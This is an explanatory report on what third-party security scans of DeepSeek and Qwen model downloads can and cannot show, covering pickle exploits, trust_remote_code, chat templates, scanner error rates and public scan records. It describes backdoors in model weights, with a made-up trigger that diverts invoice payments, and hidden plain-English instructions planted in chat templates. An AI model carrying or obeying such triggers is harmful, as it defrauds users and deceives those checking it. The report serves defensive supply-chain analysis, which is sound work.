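# What third-party security scans of DeepSeek and Qwen model files can establish

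## What is in a model download and what a scan can ask about it

DeepSeek and Qwen are families of large language models from China. DeepSeek is developed by a Hangzhou company of the same name, and Qwen by a team at the technology group Alibaba. Both have open weights, so anyone can download the numbers that make up the trained model, run them on their own machine and alter them. Most people download them from Hugging Face, the main site that hosts models (a "hub"). Because the files come from strangers and often end up inside company networks, security firms scan them, hubs put labels next to them, and academics and rival developers test how the models behave. The public tends to hear only that a model is "safe", but what that covers depends on which part of the download somebody examined.

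### The files

The files that make up a released model are called its checkpoint. A copy of Qwen3.6-27B on Hugging Face is typical. Nearly all of its size comes from 15 weight files, which hold the model's 27 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A short text file, config.json, gives the model's dimensions, which the loading software uses to arrange those numbers. The tokenizer files define the fragments that the software splits text into before the model processes it. The chat template, 154 lines in a templating language called Jinja, turns a conversation into the single string of text that the model receives.

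The template can add text that the user never typed. According to a hobbyist's notes that Interfaze reproduces, the template for the newer Qwen3.8 sets the level of reasoning by inserting instructions into the system prompt, the text that precedes a conversation and tells the model how to behave. Anyone who reposts the model can open the template file in a text editor and add an instruction, including one that appears only when the user mentions a certain company.

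DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, has no Jinja template. DeepSeek instead supplies a folder of Python scripts that do the same job, and a second folder with code for converting the weights and running the model locally. The August 2026 release, which supersedes the earlier preview according to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, is packaged the same way. Someone who follows the instructions therefore runs DeepSeek's Python code as well as loading its weights.

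### Pickle, safetensors and GGUF

Developers can store weights in several formats, and the format determines whether opening the file is dangerous. Pickle is Python's general format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and one of those instructions can call a function with given arguments. Whoever writes the file chooses the function, which may harmlessly assemble a table of numbers or may pass a command to the operating system. Python can call it while the file is still opening, before anyone has prompted the model. PyTorch, the library in which researchers build most language models, used pickle by default. According to Hugging Face's *Model safety*, every model in that format could for a long time run unintended code on loading, and users mostly ignored the warning in Python's documentation.

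Hugging Face created safetensors to fix that vulnerability. A safetensors file begins with an index that gives the name, type, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The format has no instruction for calling a function. DeepSeek used it to release the weights of DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that made the company famous in January 2025. Martin, Stangl and colleagues (2025) noted in *DeepSh\*t*, a review of R1 for the security firm HiddenLayer, that safetensors has no known vulnerabilities like pickle's.

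GGUF is the format of llama.cpp, a program that runs models on ordinary computers. A GGUF download packs the weights together with the tokenizer and usually the chat template. The weights are generally quantised, or stored with fewer bits per number than in the original, which saves memory but loses some precision. teamblobfish's *DeepSeek V4 Pro GGUF* is a third-party conversion to this format. GGUF carries no Python code, but the chat template is inside the file, where few users look.

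### Code that comes with the model

Loading a model can be unsafe even if its weight format is harmless, because a new architecture needs new code. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, contains the code for many known designs. When developers invent a design that the library lacks, they put the Python code for it in the repository with the weights, and the configuration file links the model to that code. For example, the configuration file for an older DeepSeek chat model on Hugging Face has an "auto_map" entry that pairs each component Transformers has to load with a Python class in the repository, such as DeepseekForCausalLM in modeling_deepseek.py. To build the model, the library fetches that Python file and runs it.

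Python code in a model repository is supposed to run only if the user has switched on a setting named trust_remote_code. With the setting on, whatever Python the repository contains runs on the user's machine, with the user's access to files and network. The cloud host Exoscale allows the setting only for a fixed list of publishers, according to its *Trusted model providers*.

DeepSeek-R1 needed the `trust_remote_code` setting. Martin and colleagues reviewed the code in the official repository and found nothing overtly malicious, but they warned that this "can change at a moment's notice" and may not hold for derivatives. A launch command in R1's README, in a copy on Hugging Face, also turns the setting on for a smaller model that DeepSeek built on Qwen. It may be there only out of habit, since DeepSeek says there that these smaller models work like any other Qwen or Llama model, and the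 command just above omits the setting. The loading example on DeepSeek's page for V4-Pro omits it too, which suggests that Transformers now contains the necessary code. The setting doesn't control V4's encoding scripts, because users run those themselves.

The setting has also failed because of a flaw, CVE-2026-4372, that let a model's code run even when the user had refused permission. The flaw affected Transformers from version 4.56.0 until version 5.3.0 fixed it in March 2026, according to an article reposted on longform.social. CERT Coordination Center's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) describes a milder flaw, in which the library copies a certain Python file from the repository to the user's disk before it prompts the user for consent. It still prompts before running the file, but the copy stays after a refusal, and a later load that the user does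 trust could use it.

### Official checkpoints and reuploads

A checkpoint is official if the developer's account posted it, which on Hugging Face means deepseek-ai or Qwen. A copy from any other account is a reupload. Some reuploads are duplicates. The R1 copy with the README just described is posted under an unrelated name and began as a duplicate of DeepSeek's whole repository, including the company's logo and its MIT licence, which permits such copying. The new owner can later replace any file in the copy.

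Other reuploads change the model. Their makers quantise it, fine-tune it (train it further on new examples), merge it with another model, or publish an adapter, which is a small file of adjustments applied to the original weights. FriendliAI lists a merge of Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.8-27B whose maker took a weighted average of the two models' numbers in each of 1,199 blocks. Alibaba never released the resulting weights, but they come with Qwen3.8's configuration, tokenizer and template.

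Official checkpoints can also change, because developers can revise their files and outsiders can propose edits. For example, *Update chat_template.jinja*, by edwardyoon79, proposed adding a missing branch for Qwen's reasoning levels. Such an edit enters the official version only if the repository's owner accepts it, but a scan from last month may have covered different files under the same name.

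Counts of altered versions of Qwen differ. Hugging Face's August 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research, gives 151,448 derivatives on the hub, with 180 to 210 new ones a day during the first seven months of the year. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 in a statement to Fortune (2026). TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* gives both figures. The gap may come partly from different counting rules. In a spring report, Hugging Face counted about 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or over 200,000 if every model with a Qwen tag is included, according to Intelligibberish's summary in *Open Source AI Wins* (2026).

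DeepSeek's figure is far smaller, at 7,439 derivatives in Hugging Face's undated table *hf derivatives monthly*, including 3,131 fine-tuned models, 2,100 adapters and 1,748 quantised versions. The same table lists 134,553 derivatives for Qwen, so it is probably some months older than the August count. The families also overlap, because DeepSeek made four of its six small R1 models by fine-tuning Qwen2.5, and anything built on those four descends from both.

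Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* uses a stricter count, leaving out derivatives with five downloads or fewer, because Hugging Face registers any web request for a model's files as a download, which makes the figures noisy. By any of these counts, a good part of the public now gets models from people who repackage them rather than directly from the developers. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) calls these repackagers a new layer of intermediaries. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the August report, counts 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, of which Qwen itself published 54, or fewer than one in 500. These figures don't measure how often people choose the official files, but someone who picks a GGUF file from a search page will usually be looking at a third party's conversion.

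### Four questions inside the word "safe"

Someone who wants to know whether a download is safe may mean any of these:

1. Does loading the files run hostile code?
2. Are these the publisher's files?
3. Does the model descend from the base that its page names?
4. Do the weights hide a behaviour that some particular input sets off?

The answers to these questions can differ for the same file. A GGUF conversion of Qwen cannot match the official files byte for byte, because its maker has rewritten nearly every number, but it may still have been made honestly and run no code. An exact copy of an official checkpoint is authentic even if the developer put something harmful into the weights. A fine-tuned model may descend from the base model its page names and still be harmful because of the fine-tuning.

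Hugging Face's "Safe" label is about whether a file contains hostile code that could harm the computer that opens it. In osllmai-community's reupload of *DeepSeek-R1*, the label appeared next to individual weight files of 4.3 GB each. The repository as a whole carries the tag "custom_code", a sign that the model may need Python from outside the library. Hugging Face had not established how the model would behave in every conversation, so a user who takes the label to rule out hidden behaviour is misreading it.

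### Backdoors in the weights

A weight-level backdoor is a harmful behaviour that someone has trained or edited into a model's weights and that appears only in response to a trigger. The trigger is a feature of the input, such as a phrase, a date, a topic or a type of user.

Suppose a firm uses a fine-tuned Qwen model to read invoices and prepare payments. The model handles thousands of invoices correctly, but when the supplier's name is "Halden Freight", it replaces the bank account number with another one. The name is the trigger, and the substitution is the backdoor. The weight files are in safetensors format, have the same layout and size as those of any other fine-tuned copy, and run no code. They differ only in the values of the numbers they store, and no single number has to look odd.

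The same fraud could be written into the chat template, as a rule that adds a secret instruction whenever the name occurs. That would also be a backdoor, but a person could read it by opening the template, unlike a weight-level backdoor.

Concealment matters to the definition of a backdoor because models also respond differently to different inputs in ways that anyone can find. When Martin and colleagues asked R1 in English where Tiananmen Square is, it refused to answer, but it gave the location when they asked in Chinese. Language acted as a switch, but two obvious questions were enough to expose it, and it fits the censorship the team found on other topics. They also found that a two-year-old jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to bypass its restrictions) worked on R1. This visible weakness is not evidence of a planted backdoor, and fixing it would not be evidence that R1 has none.

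Downloaders usually have no record of the training to consult. *Economies of Open Intelligence* finds that models with available training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025. DeepSeek's model card for V4-Pro lists the amount of training text, more than 32 trillion tokens (word fragments), but not its sources.

### What a clean result is worth

Any check can flag a harmless file (a false positive) or pass a malicious one (a false negative). A clean result means that a scan or test reported no findings, and how reassuring it is depends on both error rates.

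Suppose that 20 of the 151,448 Qwen derivatives contained hostile code, and that a scanner wrongly flagged 1% of harmless repositories and missed 10% of hostile ones. (All three figures, the 20 and the two rates, are made up.) The scanner would catch 18 of the 20. It would also flag about 1,500 innocent repositories, so nearly 99% of its alarms would be false. A clean result would be worth a fair amount, however. If $\alpha$ is the false-positive rate and $\beta$ the false-negative rate, then

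odds of a hostile file after a clean result = odds before × $\beta/(1-\alpha)$

With these rates the factor is 0.1/0.99, or about a tenth, so the chance that a given repository is hostile falls from about 1 in 7,600 to about 1 in 75,000.

The same scanner would pass the invoice model 99% of the time, as often as it passes a harmless model, because it looks for code and the invoice model contains none. The factor is 0.99/0.99, or 1, so a clean result doesn't change the odds of a backdoor. A clean result is evidence only about the list of threats the scanner checks for. It can be strong evidence about those if somebody has measured the error rates, but it is no evidence about any other threat, however good the scanner is.

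Adding hidden triggers to the list does not fix this by itself, because somebody still has to estimate the false-negative rate. Researchers can measure that rate on backdoors they planted themselves, but they have a much harder time judging how well it applies to a backdoor made by someone who knows the test and wants to beat it.

File scans come first because they look for hostile code and can run before anyone loads the model. Hashes and signatures then show whether the files are the publisher's, and lineage tests compare a modified model with its supposed base. In behavioural tests, researchers run the model on chosen inputs to see whether it treats some users or topics worse, or watch what it does when it has tools and a network connection. Researchers can go further by searching for an unknown trigger or inspecting the weights directly, with or without a trusted copy for comparison.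 Finally, mathematical proofs show that some planted backdoors escape every efficient test, though there is a question of how far these proofs apply to models like DeepSeek's and Qwen's.

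## How file scanners look for malicious code

A file scanner uses static analysis, which means it examines a checkpoint's files without loading the model, so any hostile code in them does not run. Most of the work has focused on the pickle format, which remains common even though safer formats exist. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) searched 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories that appeared between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle-based models in 929 of them (9.3%), including models from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

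### Reading a pickle without running it

Scanners look only for the few pickle instructions, or opcodes, that import a function from a Python library, call it, or change an object already in memory. According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, a pickle cannot contain functions, only references to functions already on the user's machine. An attacker therefore has to import a function useful for the attack, and scanners search for those imports.

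The same documentation includes a harmless example, a file that stores one sentence and also prints a message when somebody opens it. The first instruction imports `exec`, a built-in Python function that runs text as code. The next instructions supply a single print command as text, and then an instruction named REDUCE calls `exec` on it. Ordinary instructions then rebuild the stored sentence. Because the user still gets the right data, code that printed no message could run without anyone noticing.

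A scan of this file goes as follows:

1. The scanner finds the pickle. Libraries such as PyTorch can pack it inside an archive, so the scanner has to unpack the file the way the library would.
2. It reads the opcodes in order, using a tool such as Python's pickletools module, which lists the instructions without carrying them out.
3. It records every function that the instructions import. Here there is only `exec`.
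4. It looks up each name in a list of permitted functions, a list of forbidden ones, or both.
5. It returns a verdict. `exec` can run anything, so this file is unsafe. A file that imports only permitted functions is safe, and many scanners have a middle verdict, "suspicious" or "caution", for imports that could be either.

Scanners differ mostly in the fourth step. ModelScan, an open-source scanner, uses a list of forbidden functions (a denylist), according to Qin and colleagues. Fickling, which its maker adapted for AI models in 2025 (Trail of Bits, *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner*, 2025), uses a list of permitted functions (an allowlist). Hugging Face's picklescan combines the two. A denylist misses any dangerous function that isn't on it, while an allowlist flags every unlisted function, including those that honest developers need. Hugging Face maintains its lists on a best-effort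 basis and warns users that the check is "not 100% foolproof".

Anyone can see scan results in *42-eicar-street*, a public test repository where mcpotato, a Hugging Face employee, collects files that scanners should flag. One of them, danger.dat, is a 66-byte pickle. Hugging Face labels it "Unsafe" and lists the one import it detected, `builtins.eval`, which evaluates text as a Python expression. Two other files labeled "Unsafe" are copies of the EICAR test file, a harmless string that antivirus makers agreed to detect so that people can check that their software works.

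An older copy of the page for mcpotato's *danger.dat* shows "No virus" next to the detected `eval` import. Both results were correct, since the antivirus program had found no known malware and the pickle scan had found a function that can run arbitrary code.

### The scanners on Hugging Face

The antivirus program is ClamAV, a free, open-source tool from Cisco. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* states that ClamAV scans every file each time somebody saves a change to a repository. In August 2025 Cisco released an update that detects code hidden in common model files, such as those ending in .pt and .pkl, so the warning in Hugging Face's pickle documentation that ClamAV doesn't cover pickle exploits is out of date. Cisco also took over scanning every public file on the hub, so "Cisco" and "ClamAV" refer to the same check.

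Picklescan does the import check described above. Hugging Face built it with Microsoft, according to JFrog (2025). Picklescan and ClamAV were both running before outside security firms began adding their own scanners.

The first of these was Protect AI's Guardian, which Hugging Face added in October 2024, according to an announcement that mcpotato co-wrote. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* describes it as catching exploits in pickle, Keras (another library for building models) and other formats. Protect AI also pays outsiders to report new ways of hiding code in model files. According to its *4M Models Scanned* (2025), it had received more than 200 reports by April 2025 and used them to improve the scanner. The security company Palo Alto Networks completed its purchase of Protect AI on 22 July 2025, according to its *Extends AI security leadership with comprehensive protection for the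 entire AI lifecycle* (2025). Guardian's threat reports now carry the name of Palo Alto Networks' product Prisma AIRS.

JFrog, a software security company, partnered with Hugging Face in March 2025. Its scanner covers pickle, TensorFlow, ONNX, GGUF and configuration files. When it finds code inside a model, it extracts the code and analyses what it does, which Hugging Face says should reduce false positives.

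VirusTotal (2025), a service that collects the results of many antivirus programs, followed in October 2025. In *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security*, Carreira and Quintero describe its task as checking the files in more than 2.2 million public model and dataset repositories against a database of known malware. VirusTotal already runs ClamAV, and at the time it was also adding picklescan and ModelScan to its own tools. Five clean results next to a file are therefore weaker evidence than five independent scans, because some of them come from the same software.

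The site condenses these results into one label, which *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found is the most severe one given by any scanner. The study's test files showed how a Keras model could run hostile code. For one of these, picklescan reported that the file was not a pickle, ClamAV reported no issue, and only Protect AI raised an alarm, so the final label was "Unsafe". Under the same rule, a false alarm from one scanner can set the final label. The study found that two scanners flagged harmless Lambda layers, Keras components that can hold arbitrary Python code but often have an innocent use.

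The most-severe rule also means that a new scanner can add warnings to the hub but cannot remove any. If JFrog finds a flagged file harmless, its own report shows this, but the overall label stays the same until the other scanner's result changes.

A file may have no label. According to Hugging Face, this can mean that the file is waiting to be scanned, that a scan is in progress, or that an error occurred. Of the 9,544 pickle-based models that Qin and colleagues found, 685 (about 7%) had no valid result. The most popular of these came from IBM's Granite account and had 2.6 million downloads a month.

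### What the hub-wide totals count

By 1 April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories. It reported 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models, or almost seven per flagged model. The flagged models amount to just under 4% of the repositories.

Protect AI considers code unsafe if it could run, whatever the developer intended, on the grounds that attackers can make harmful code look innocent. The figure of 51,700 is therefore not a count of malicious models. Protect AI uses the threat code PAIT-PKL-100 for pickles with code it has judged malicious, and PAIT-PKL-101 for pickles with a suspicious element it has not conclusively judged malicious or harmless. The total of 352,000 combines such categories, so readers can't infer from it how many attacks were on the hub.

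The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) wrongly cites all 352,000 issues as real-world evidence of suspicious structures inside neural networks. Protect AI counted every type of issue, including ordinary pickle code.

Later totals are hard to compare with this one. On a 2026 product page, Palo Alto Networks claims more than 3 million "third-party artifacts". That is fewer than the 4.47 million versions from a year earlier, presumably because the company now counts something different. The page doesn't include the number of flagged models.

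Qin and colleagues provide a more recent count for popular repositories. Of 8,859 pickle-based files with a valid Hugging Face result, 5,840 were labelled "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe", so about a third carried a warning. Users who see warnings that often will probably learn to ignore them. JFrog made this complaint in 2025, when more than 28,000 models on the hub were labelled "suspicious", including one with 3 million downloads a month.

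### How often the scanners are wrong

JFrog analysed all the models that Hugging Face had flagged as unsafe because of a pickle scan and concluded that more than 96% of the flags were false positives. The exact figure deserves some caution because JFrog relied on its own analysis and was launching a competing scanner at the time. In the same announcement, JFrog also claimed that its scanner "eliminates 96% of current false positives", which is a different quantity. Qin and colleagues, who had no commercial product to sell, reached a broadly similar result a year later when they classed all 21 of the "unsafe" files in their sample as benign.

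Many of these false alarms come from `getattr`, a Python function that fetches part of an object by name. Some object-detection models use it while loading to fetch their own "forward" function, which processes an image. An attacker could use it to fetch the function that sends commands to the operating system. Both uses import `getattr` and differ only in the arguments, so a scanner that compares names alone has to flag both or neither. In one of JFrog's examples, the scanners on the hub flagged a harmless test file.

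When hostile files are rare, a large share of even a good scanner's alarms can be false. To measure a scanner's error rates, researchers need a set of files already known to be hostile or harmless. Qin and colleagues assembled one, as did Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond F1*, a benchmark from eBay.

| Scanner | Files with a usable verdict, Qin | False alarms, Qin | Files with a usable verdict, Lan | False alarms, Lan |
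|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 69.8% | 4.2% | 49.6% | 0% |
| picklescan | 97.5% | 25.4% | not tested | not tested |
| Fickling | 98.3% | 99.6% | 81.5% | 100% |
| ModelAudit | not tested | not tested | 100% | 92.3% |

The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless files that a scanner flagged, counting only files on which it gave a verdict. The rates would probably be lower for an average file on the hub. Qin and colleagues used 706 harmless files, of which 685 had no hub result and the hub had marked 21 as unsafe. They left out the thousands that the hub had passed. Lan and colleagues generated their files artificially, and most of the harmless ones contained unusual instructions that a careful scanner should notice. They point out that a warning about such a file has some use even if the file contains nothing malicious.

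ModelScan looks much better than the other scanners only if the files it failed to analyze are excluded. Lan and colleagues tested it on 135 groups of files, 70 known to be malicious and 65 known to be harmless. It classified 67 groups, all correctly, but failed to complete its analysis of the other 68, including 48 of the malicious ones.

The value of a clean result from ModelScan therefore depends on how a company's software treats unfinished scans. If the software counts only completed scans, no malicious file in the benchmark gets a clean result. If it treats every scan without a finding as clean, 48 of the 70 malicious groups and all 65 harmless ones pass. The factor in the formula from the last section is then (48/70)/(65/65), or about 0.69, so a clean result lowers the odds that a file is malicious by less than a third.

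Combining scanners brought little improvement. ModelAudit alone caught all 70 malicious groups but wrongly flagged 60 of the 65 harmless ones. Lan and colleagues got the same numbers when they flagged a file if any of the three scanners did, which is the rule Hugging Face uses for its label.

Scanners also miss malicious files. ModelScan failed to flag nine malicious models in the tests in *PickleBall* (2025). CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* reports two malicious models on Hugging Face that scanning missed.

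Some of the false alarms look avoidable. The scanner that Qin and colleagues built, also called DITTO, follows the pickle's instructions step by step without executing the dangerous ones, then analyses how the file uses each function it imports. In a test on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, it caught every malicious model and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. But the researchers designed both the scanner and the benchmark, so the result doesn't show how well DITTO would detect malicious code written by someone who had studied it.

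### What "Backdoor Threats" means in a report

A Guardian report has three headings. "Deserialization Threats" covers problems that arise when a model loads, and "Runtime Threats" covers problems that arise when it runs. Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Security Rules* describes the third, "Backdoor Threats", as covering models built with "alternative or hidden paths" in their behaviour. That description sounds as if it would include the invoice model from the last section, which changes the bank account number for one supplier.

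The detailed definition in Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats* is much narrower. It describes an architectural backdoor as, typically, a parallel path from input to output through the model's computation graph, which maps the model's operations and how data flows between them. Some formats, such as ONNX, store this graph in the file. The paper's example is a bank whose model reads cheques. An attacker could change the amount paid in by adding a branch that overrides the amount when a small mark appears in the corner of the cheque. Because the branch consists of extra operations, a person can often spot it by opening the model in a graph viewer, as Palo Alto Networks recommends.

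The invoice model has no extra branch, because the fraud is in the values of its weights. Safetensors and GGUF files don't contain a full computation graph, because the loading software supplies the connections. Guardian's documentation has entries for architectural backdoors in ONNX and in TensorFlow's SavedModel format, and JFrog's *ONNX-BACKDOOR* also concerns hidden paths in a graph. So if a scan of a typical DeepSeek or Qwen download lists nothing under "Backdoor Threats", that is no evidence about backdoors in the weights.

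One remedy Palo Alto Networks suggests for this finding is to consider converting the model to safetensors. Conversion would discard a malicious branch along with the rest of the graph, but it would leave a backdoor in the weights intact.

Without further analysis, an "architectural backdoor" flag is weak evidence of an attack, because honest developers also build branching models. In July 2026, Guardian flagged a model from NVIDIA with the description "ONNX Model Contains Architectural Backdoor" but rated it only "Suspicious", according to Palo Alto Networks' *nvidia / GEAR-SONIC*. The company's *dyingc / ppo-SnowballTarget* gives the same description and verdict for a small game-playing agent. Neither report identifies a trigger or explains what the suspicious path does. According to the company's rule documentation, the flag means that the model has at least one non-standard path that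 somebody should investigate.

### What the scans leave out

The most obvious gap is Python code that comes with a model. ClamAV and VirusTotal compare it with known malware, which is of little help against code written for a single repository. Palo Alto Networks' examples for its load-time check include pickles, GGUF templates, archives and some configuration files, but not the modelling scripts that `trust_remote_code` allows to run. In mcpotato's test repository, the script that apparently created danger.dat is labelled "Safe". VirusTotal is developing Code Insight, which uses language models to explain what code does and might be better suited to these scripts.

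A file can also be too large to scan. Microsoft's scanner for models on its Azure cloud cannot handle files over 10 GB, according to the company's *AI model security*. Official releases usually split their weights into smaller files, but people who convert them to GGUF often publish a single file. Qwen3.6-27B at 4 bits per parameter takes up about 13.5 GB, so a single-file conversion would exceed the limit.

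Scanners check chat templates, but only for code. A malicious GGUF template can try to break out of the templating language and run commands on the user's machine, and both Guardian and JFrog list this as a threat. In a sample report from Palo Alto Networks, the term `__class__` triggers the alarm because it gives a template access to Python's internals. A secret instruction to the model in plain English contains no such term, and neither Guardian nor JFrog lists it as a threat.

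## What file scans of DeepSeek and Qwen models have found

### DeepSeek-R1 at its release

Protect AI scanned DeepSeek-R1 as soon as DeepSeek posted it in January 2025 and reported no backdoors, remote code execution or other vulnerabilities in the published files. Much of this was predictable because DeepSeek had released the weights as safetensors. The greater risk was in DeepSeek's own Python scripts, which users had to run to load R1. Protect AI found "no concerns" in those scripts at the time of writing, but it didn't describe how it had checked them.

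"No backdoors" is a narrow claim. The only kind Protect AI names in its post is the architectural backdoor, which a careful reader of R1's Python code might spot because that code defines the network's structure.

The hand review of R1 that Martin and colleagues published for HiddenLayer on 30 January similarly found nothing overtly malicious, but warned that the code could change. R1's main modelling script was identical to the one in DeepSeek-V3, the earlier model that R1 builds on, so the finding applies to that script in V3 as well. Two firms that sell competing scanners therefore agreed about the code, which is better evidence than two "Safe" labels on Hugging Face, where some of the scanners share software. The word "overtly" is important because an attacker could leave a flaw that looks like an honest programming mistake, and neither firm claimed to have ruled that out.

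Both firms were much harsher about R1's behaviour. Protect AI's automated attack tool, Recon, rated the model "High Risk" after finding it vulnerable to jailbreaks and to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. HiddenLayer advised companies not to use R1 in production, even on their own machines, until other researchers had tested it further. The same post could have been cited as evidence that R1 had passed a security review or that it had failed one.

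Both firms were selling security products. Protect AI used its post to promote Guardian for scanning files, Recon for attacking models, and Layer for controlling what goes in and out of them. HiddenLayer ended its review by promoting its own scanner and monitoring tools. Neither firm had an obvious reason to overlook problems in DeepSeek's files, since finding malware in the most talked-about model of the month would have brought it publicity. Their clean findings are therefore somewhat more credible than their warnings, which direct readers to their products.

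### Later versions of the official models

HiddenLayer's warning about changes matters in practice because DeepSeek edits its repositories after release. Protect AI's *deepseek-ai / DeepSeek-V3* lists eight changes after the one titled "Release DeepSeek-V3". Most have titles about documentation, but one fixes a Python script for converting the weights, and another is titled "Small fix", which doesn't identify what changed.

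Scans do not cover every version. V3's record lists 19 versions, six of which Protect AI never scanned. All six were steps in the original upload, so later scans probably covered the same files. The gaps are larger in Protect AI's *deepseek-ai / DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B*, the record for one of the small models that DeepSeek made by training other companies' models on R1's output. Seven of its 12 versions have no scan, including one of three edits to tokenizer_config.json, a file that often contains the chat template. Protect AI scanned the next edit to that file, but anyone who downloaded the model between the two edits got an unscanned version.

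The date at the top of such a record can be misleading. The V3 record shows "Never Scanned" above a list of 13 scanned versions. Protect AI's *deepseek-ai / DeepSeek-V3-Base* shows 24 January 2025 at the top, although the newest version in its list was scanned on 27 March. The top line apparently refers to one version, not the whole repository. The same mismatch occurs in Protect AI's *deepseek-ai / DeepSeek-OCR*, which covers a model that reads text in images, and *Qwen / Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct*, which covers a model that accepts pictures. Anyone relying on a scan has to match it to the exact version they downloaded.

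Protect AI's *Implementing Advanced Model Security for Custom Model Import in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) includes a result from the company's gateway, which checks models before they enter a corporate network. On 1 March 2025, the gateway passed the official DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with no policy violations. The result applies to a revision whose identifier begins with 6a6f4aa, and to the ten policies active at the time. It was last updated less than four seconds after it was created. Protect AI keeps a central store of scans, so the gateway probably looked up an earlier one instead of reading about 16 GB of weights again.

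Protect AI then made the same model fail in two ways. It first removed DeepSeek's MIT licence from the list of acceptable licences, and the gateway reported a violation serious enough to block the download. Later it added a pickle file, extra_data.pkl, to the model's folder. The file contained a call to `system`, which passes commands to the operating system, and the scanner reported a critical violation. After Protect AI dealt with the pickle, the model passed again. The weights were the same throughout, so the verdict changed only because of the customer's policies and the other files in the folder.

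In the same post, Protect AI implies that its scans cover more than this. It describes "Backdoor Threats" as hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and warns that a distilled model can inherit a backdoor from the larger model it was distilled from. It then tells Hugging Face's users that the scans give them "immediate confidence" about the major vulnerabilities it has discussed. But the failures it demonstrates involve only a licence and a pickle file, and the technical definition of the backdoor category is about extra paths in a model's graph. Nothing in the demonstration suggests that the gateway would have stopped the distilled model if it had inherited a backdoor from R1's weights.

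Qwen's official files have also passed security scans. Protect AI's *Qwen / Qwen3-0.6B* gives a small Qwen3 model the verdict "Safe" in July 2025 and lists its nine files, which are one safetensors file and eight text files, such as settings, vocabulary and the README. The folder contains no pickle or Python files, so anyone who knows the formats could have predicted the verdict from the file names. It also has no separate file for the chat template, so the template is probably inside tokenizer_config.json, where a secret instruction in plain English would not have changed the verdict. Palo Alto Networks' *Qwen / Qwen3-8B*, from November 2025, lists no threats for a larger model in the series.

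### Fine-tuned copies

When Protect AI wrote about R1, it had already found several fine-tuned versions of DeepSeek's models that could run arbitrary code when loaded or had suspicious structures. The company marked them "Unsafe" or "Suspicious" on the hub. It did not name them and said it was still analysing them.

Public scan records identify some later cases. Palo Alto Networks' *ygaci / Text-Style-Transfer-Finetuning-DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B-bnb-4bit-unsloth* concerns a model that, judging by its name, is one of DeepSeek's distilled models further trained to rewrite text in a different style. The scanner gave it the threat code PAIT-PYTCH-101, which means that a PyTorch file contains suspicious code that runs when the model loads.

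Four fine-tuned Qwen models have the same code. One is in Protect AI's record *aaabiao / qwen3_14b_no_think_32B_math_reject_sampling_150step*, and the other three are in Palo Alto Networks' records *vinhnguyenxu / OpenR1-Distill-Qwen3-8B-Medical*, *RuizheChen / Qwen2_5_32B_ColdStart_Temporal_GroundQA_Grounding* and *molla202 / Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct-Gensyn-Swarm-barky_invisible_hippo*. All four records come from the same scanner, and each ends with an advertisement for it.

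Other fine-tuned models passed, including those in Protect AI's *aaabiao / qwen3_14b_think_32B_math_reject_sampling_150step* and *ou474747 / DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B-rl-sft-cot...*. Protect AI's *wenjiezhou / DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B-sft* has "Unscanned" at the top, although two of the five versions have scan dates. Some of these versions have titles like "Training in progress, step 20", so the owner apparently uploaded the model during training.

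The following sample puts the official models first. "Date only" marks entries that give the date of a scan but not its result.

| Repository | Version | Scan date | Verdict | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-ai / DeepSeek-V3 | "Update bib info" | 22 Mar 2025 | date only | Protect AI |
| deepseek-ai / DeepSeek-V3-Base | "Small fix" | 27 Mar 2025 | date only | Protect AI |
| deepseek-ai / DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6a6f4aa | 1 Mar 2025 | no policy violations | Protect AI |
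| deepseek-ai / DeepSeek-OCR | "Update README.md" | 21 Nov 2025 | date only | Protect AI |
| Qwen / Qwen3-0.6B | not stated | 8 Jul 2025 | Safe | Protect AI |
| Qwen / Qwen3-8B | not stated | 21 Nov 2025 | no threats listed | Palo Alto Networks |
| Qwen / Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | "Adding `transformers` as the library name" | 21 Nov 2025 | date only | Protect AI |
| ygaci / Text-Style-Transfer... | not stated | 31 Mar 2025 | Suspicious | Palo Alto Networks |
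| wenjiezhou / DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B-sft | "Training in progress, step 20" | 31 Mar 2025 | date only | Protect AI |
| ou474747 / DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B... | not stated | 16 Jun 2025 | Safe | Protect AI |
| aaabiao / qwen3_14b_think... | not stated | 2 Jul 2025 | Safe | Protect AI |
| RuizheChen / Qwen2_5_32B_ColdStart... | not stated | 4 Jul 2025 | Suspicious | Palo Alto Networks |
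| aaabiao / qwen3_14b_no_think... | not stated | 5 Jul 2025 | Suspicious | Protect AI |
| molla202 / Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct-Gensyn-Swarm... | not stated | 23 Oct 2025 | Suspicious | Palo Alto Networks |
| vinhnguyenxu / OpenR1-Distill-Qwen3-8B-Medical | not stated | 30 Nov 2025 | Suspicious | Palo Alto Networks |

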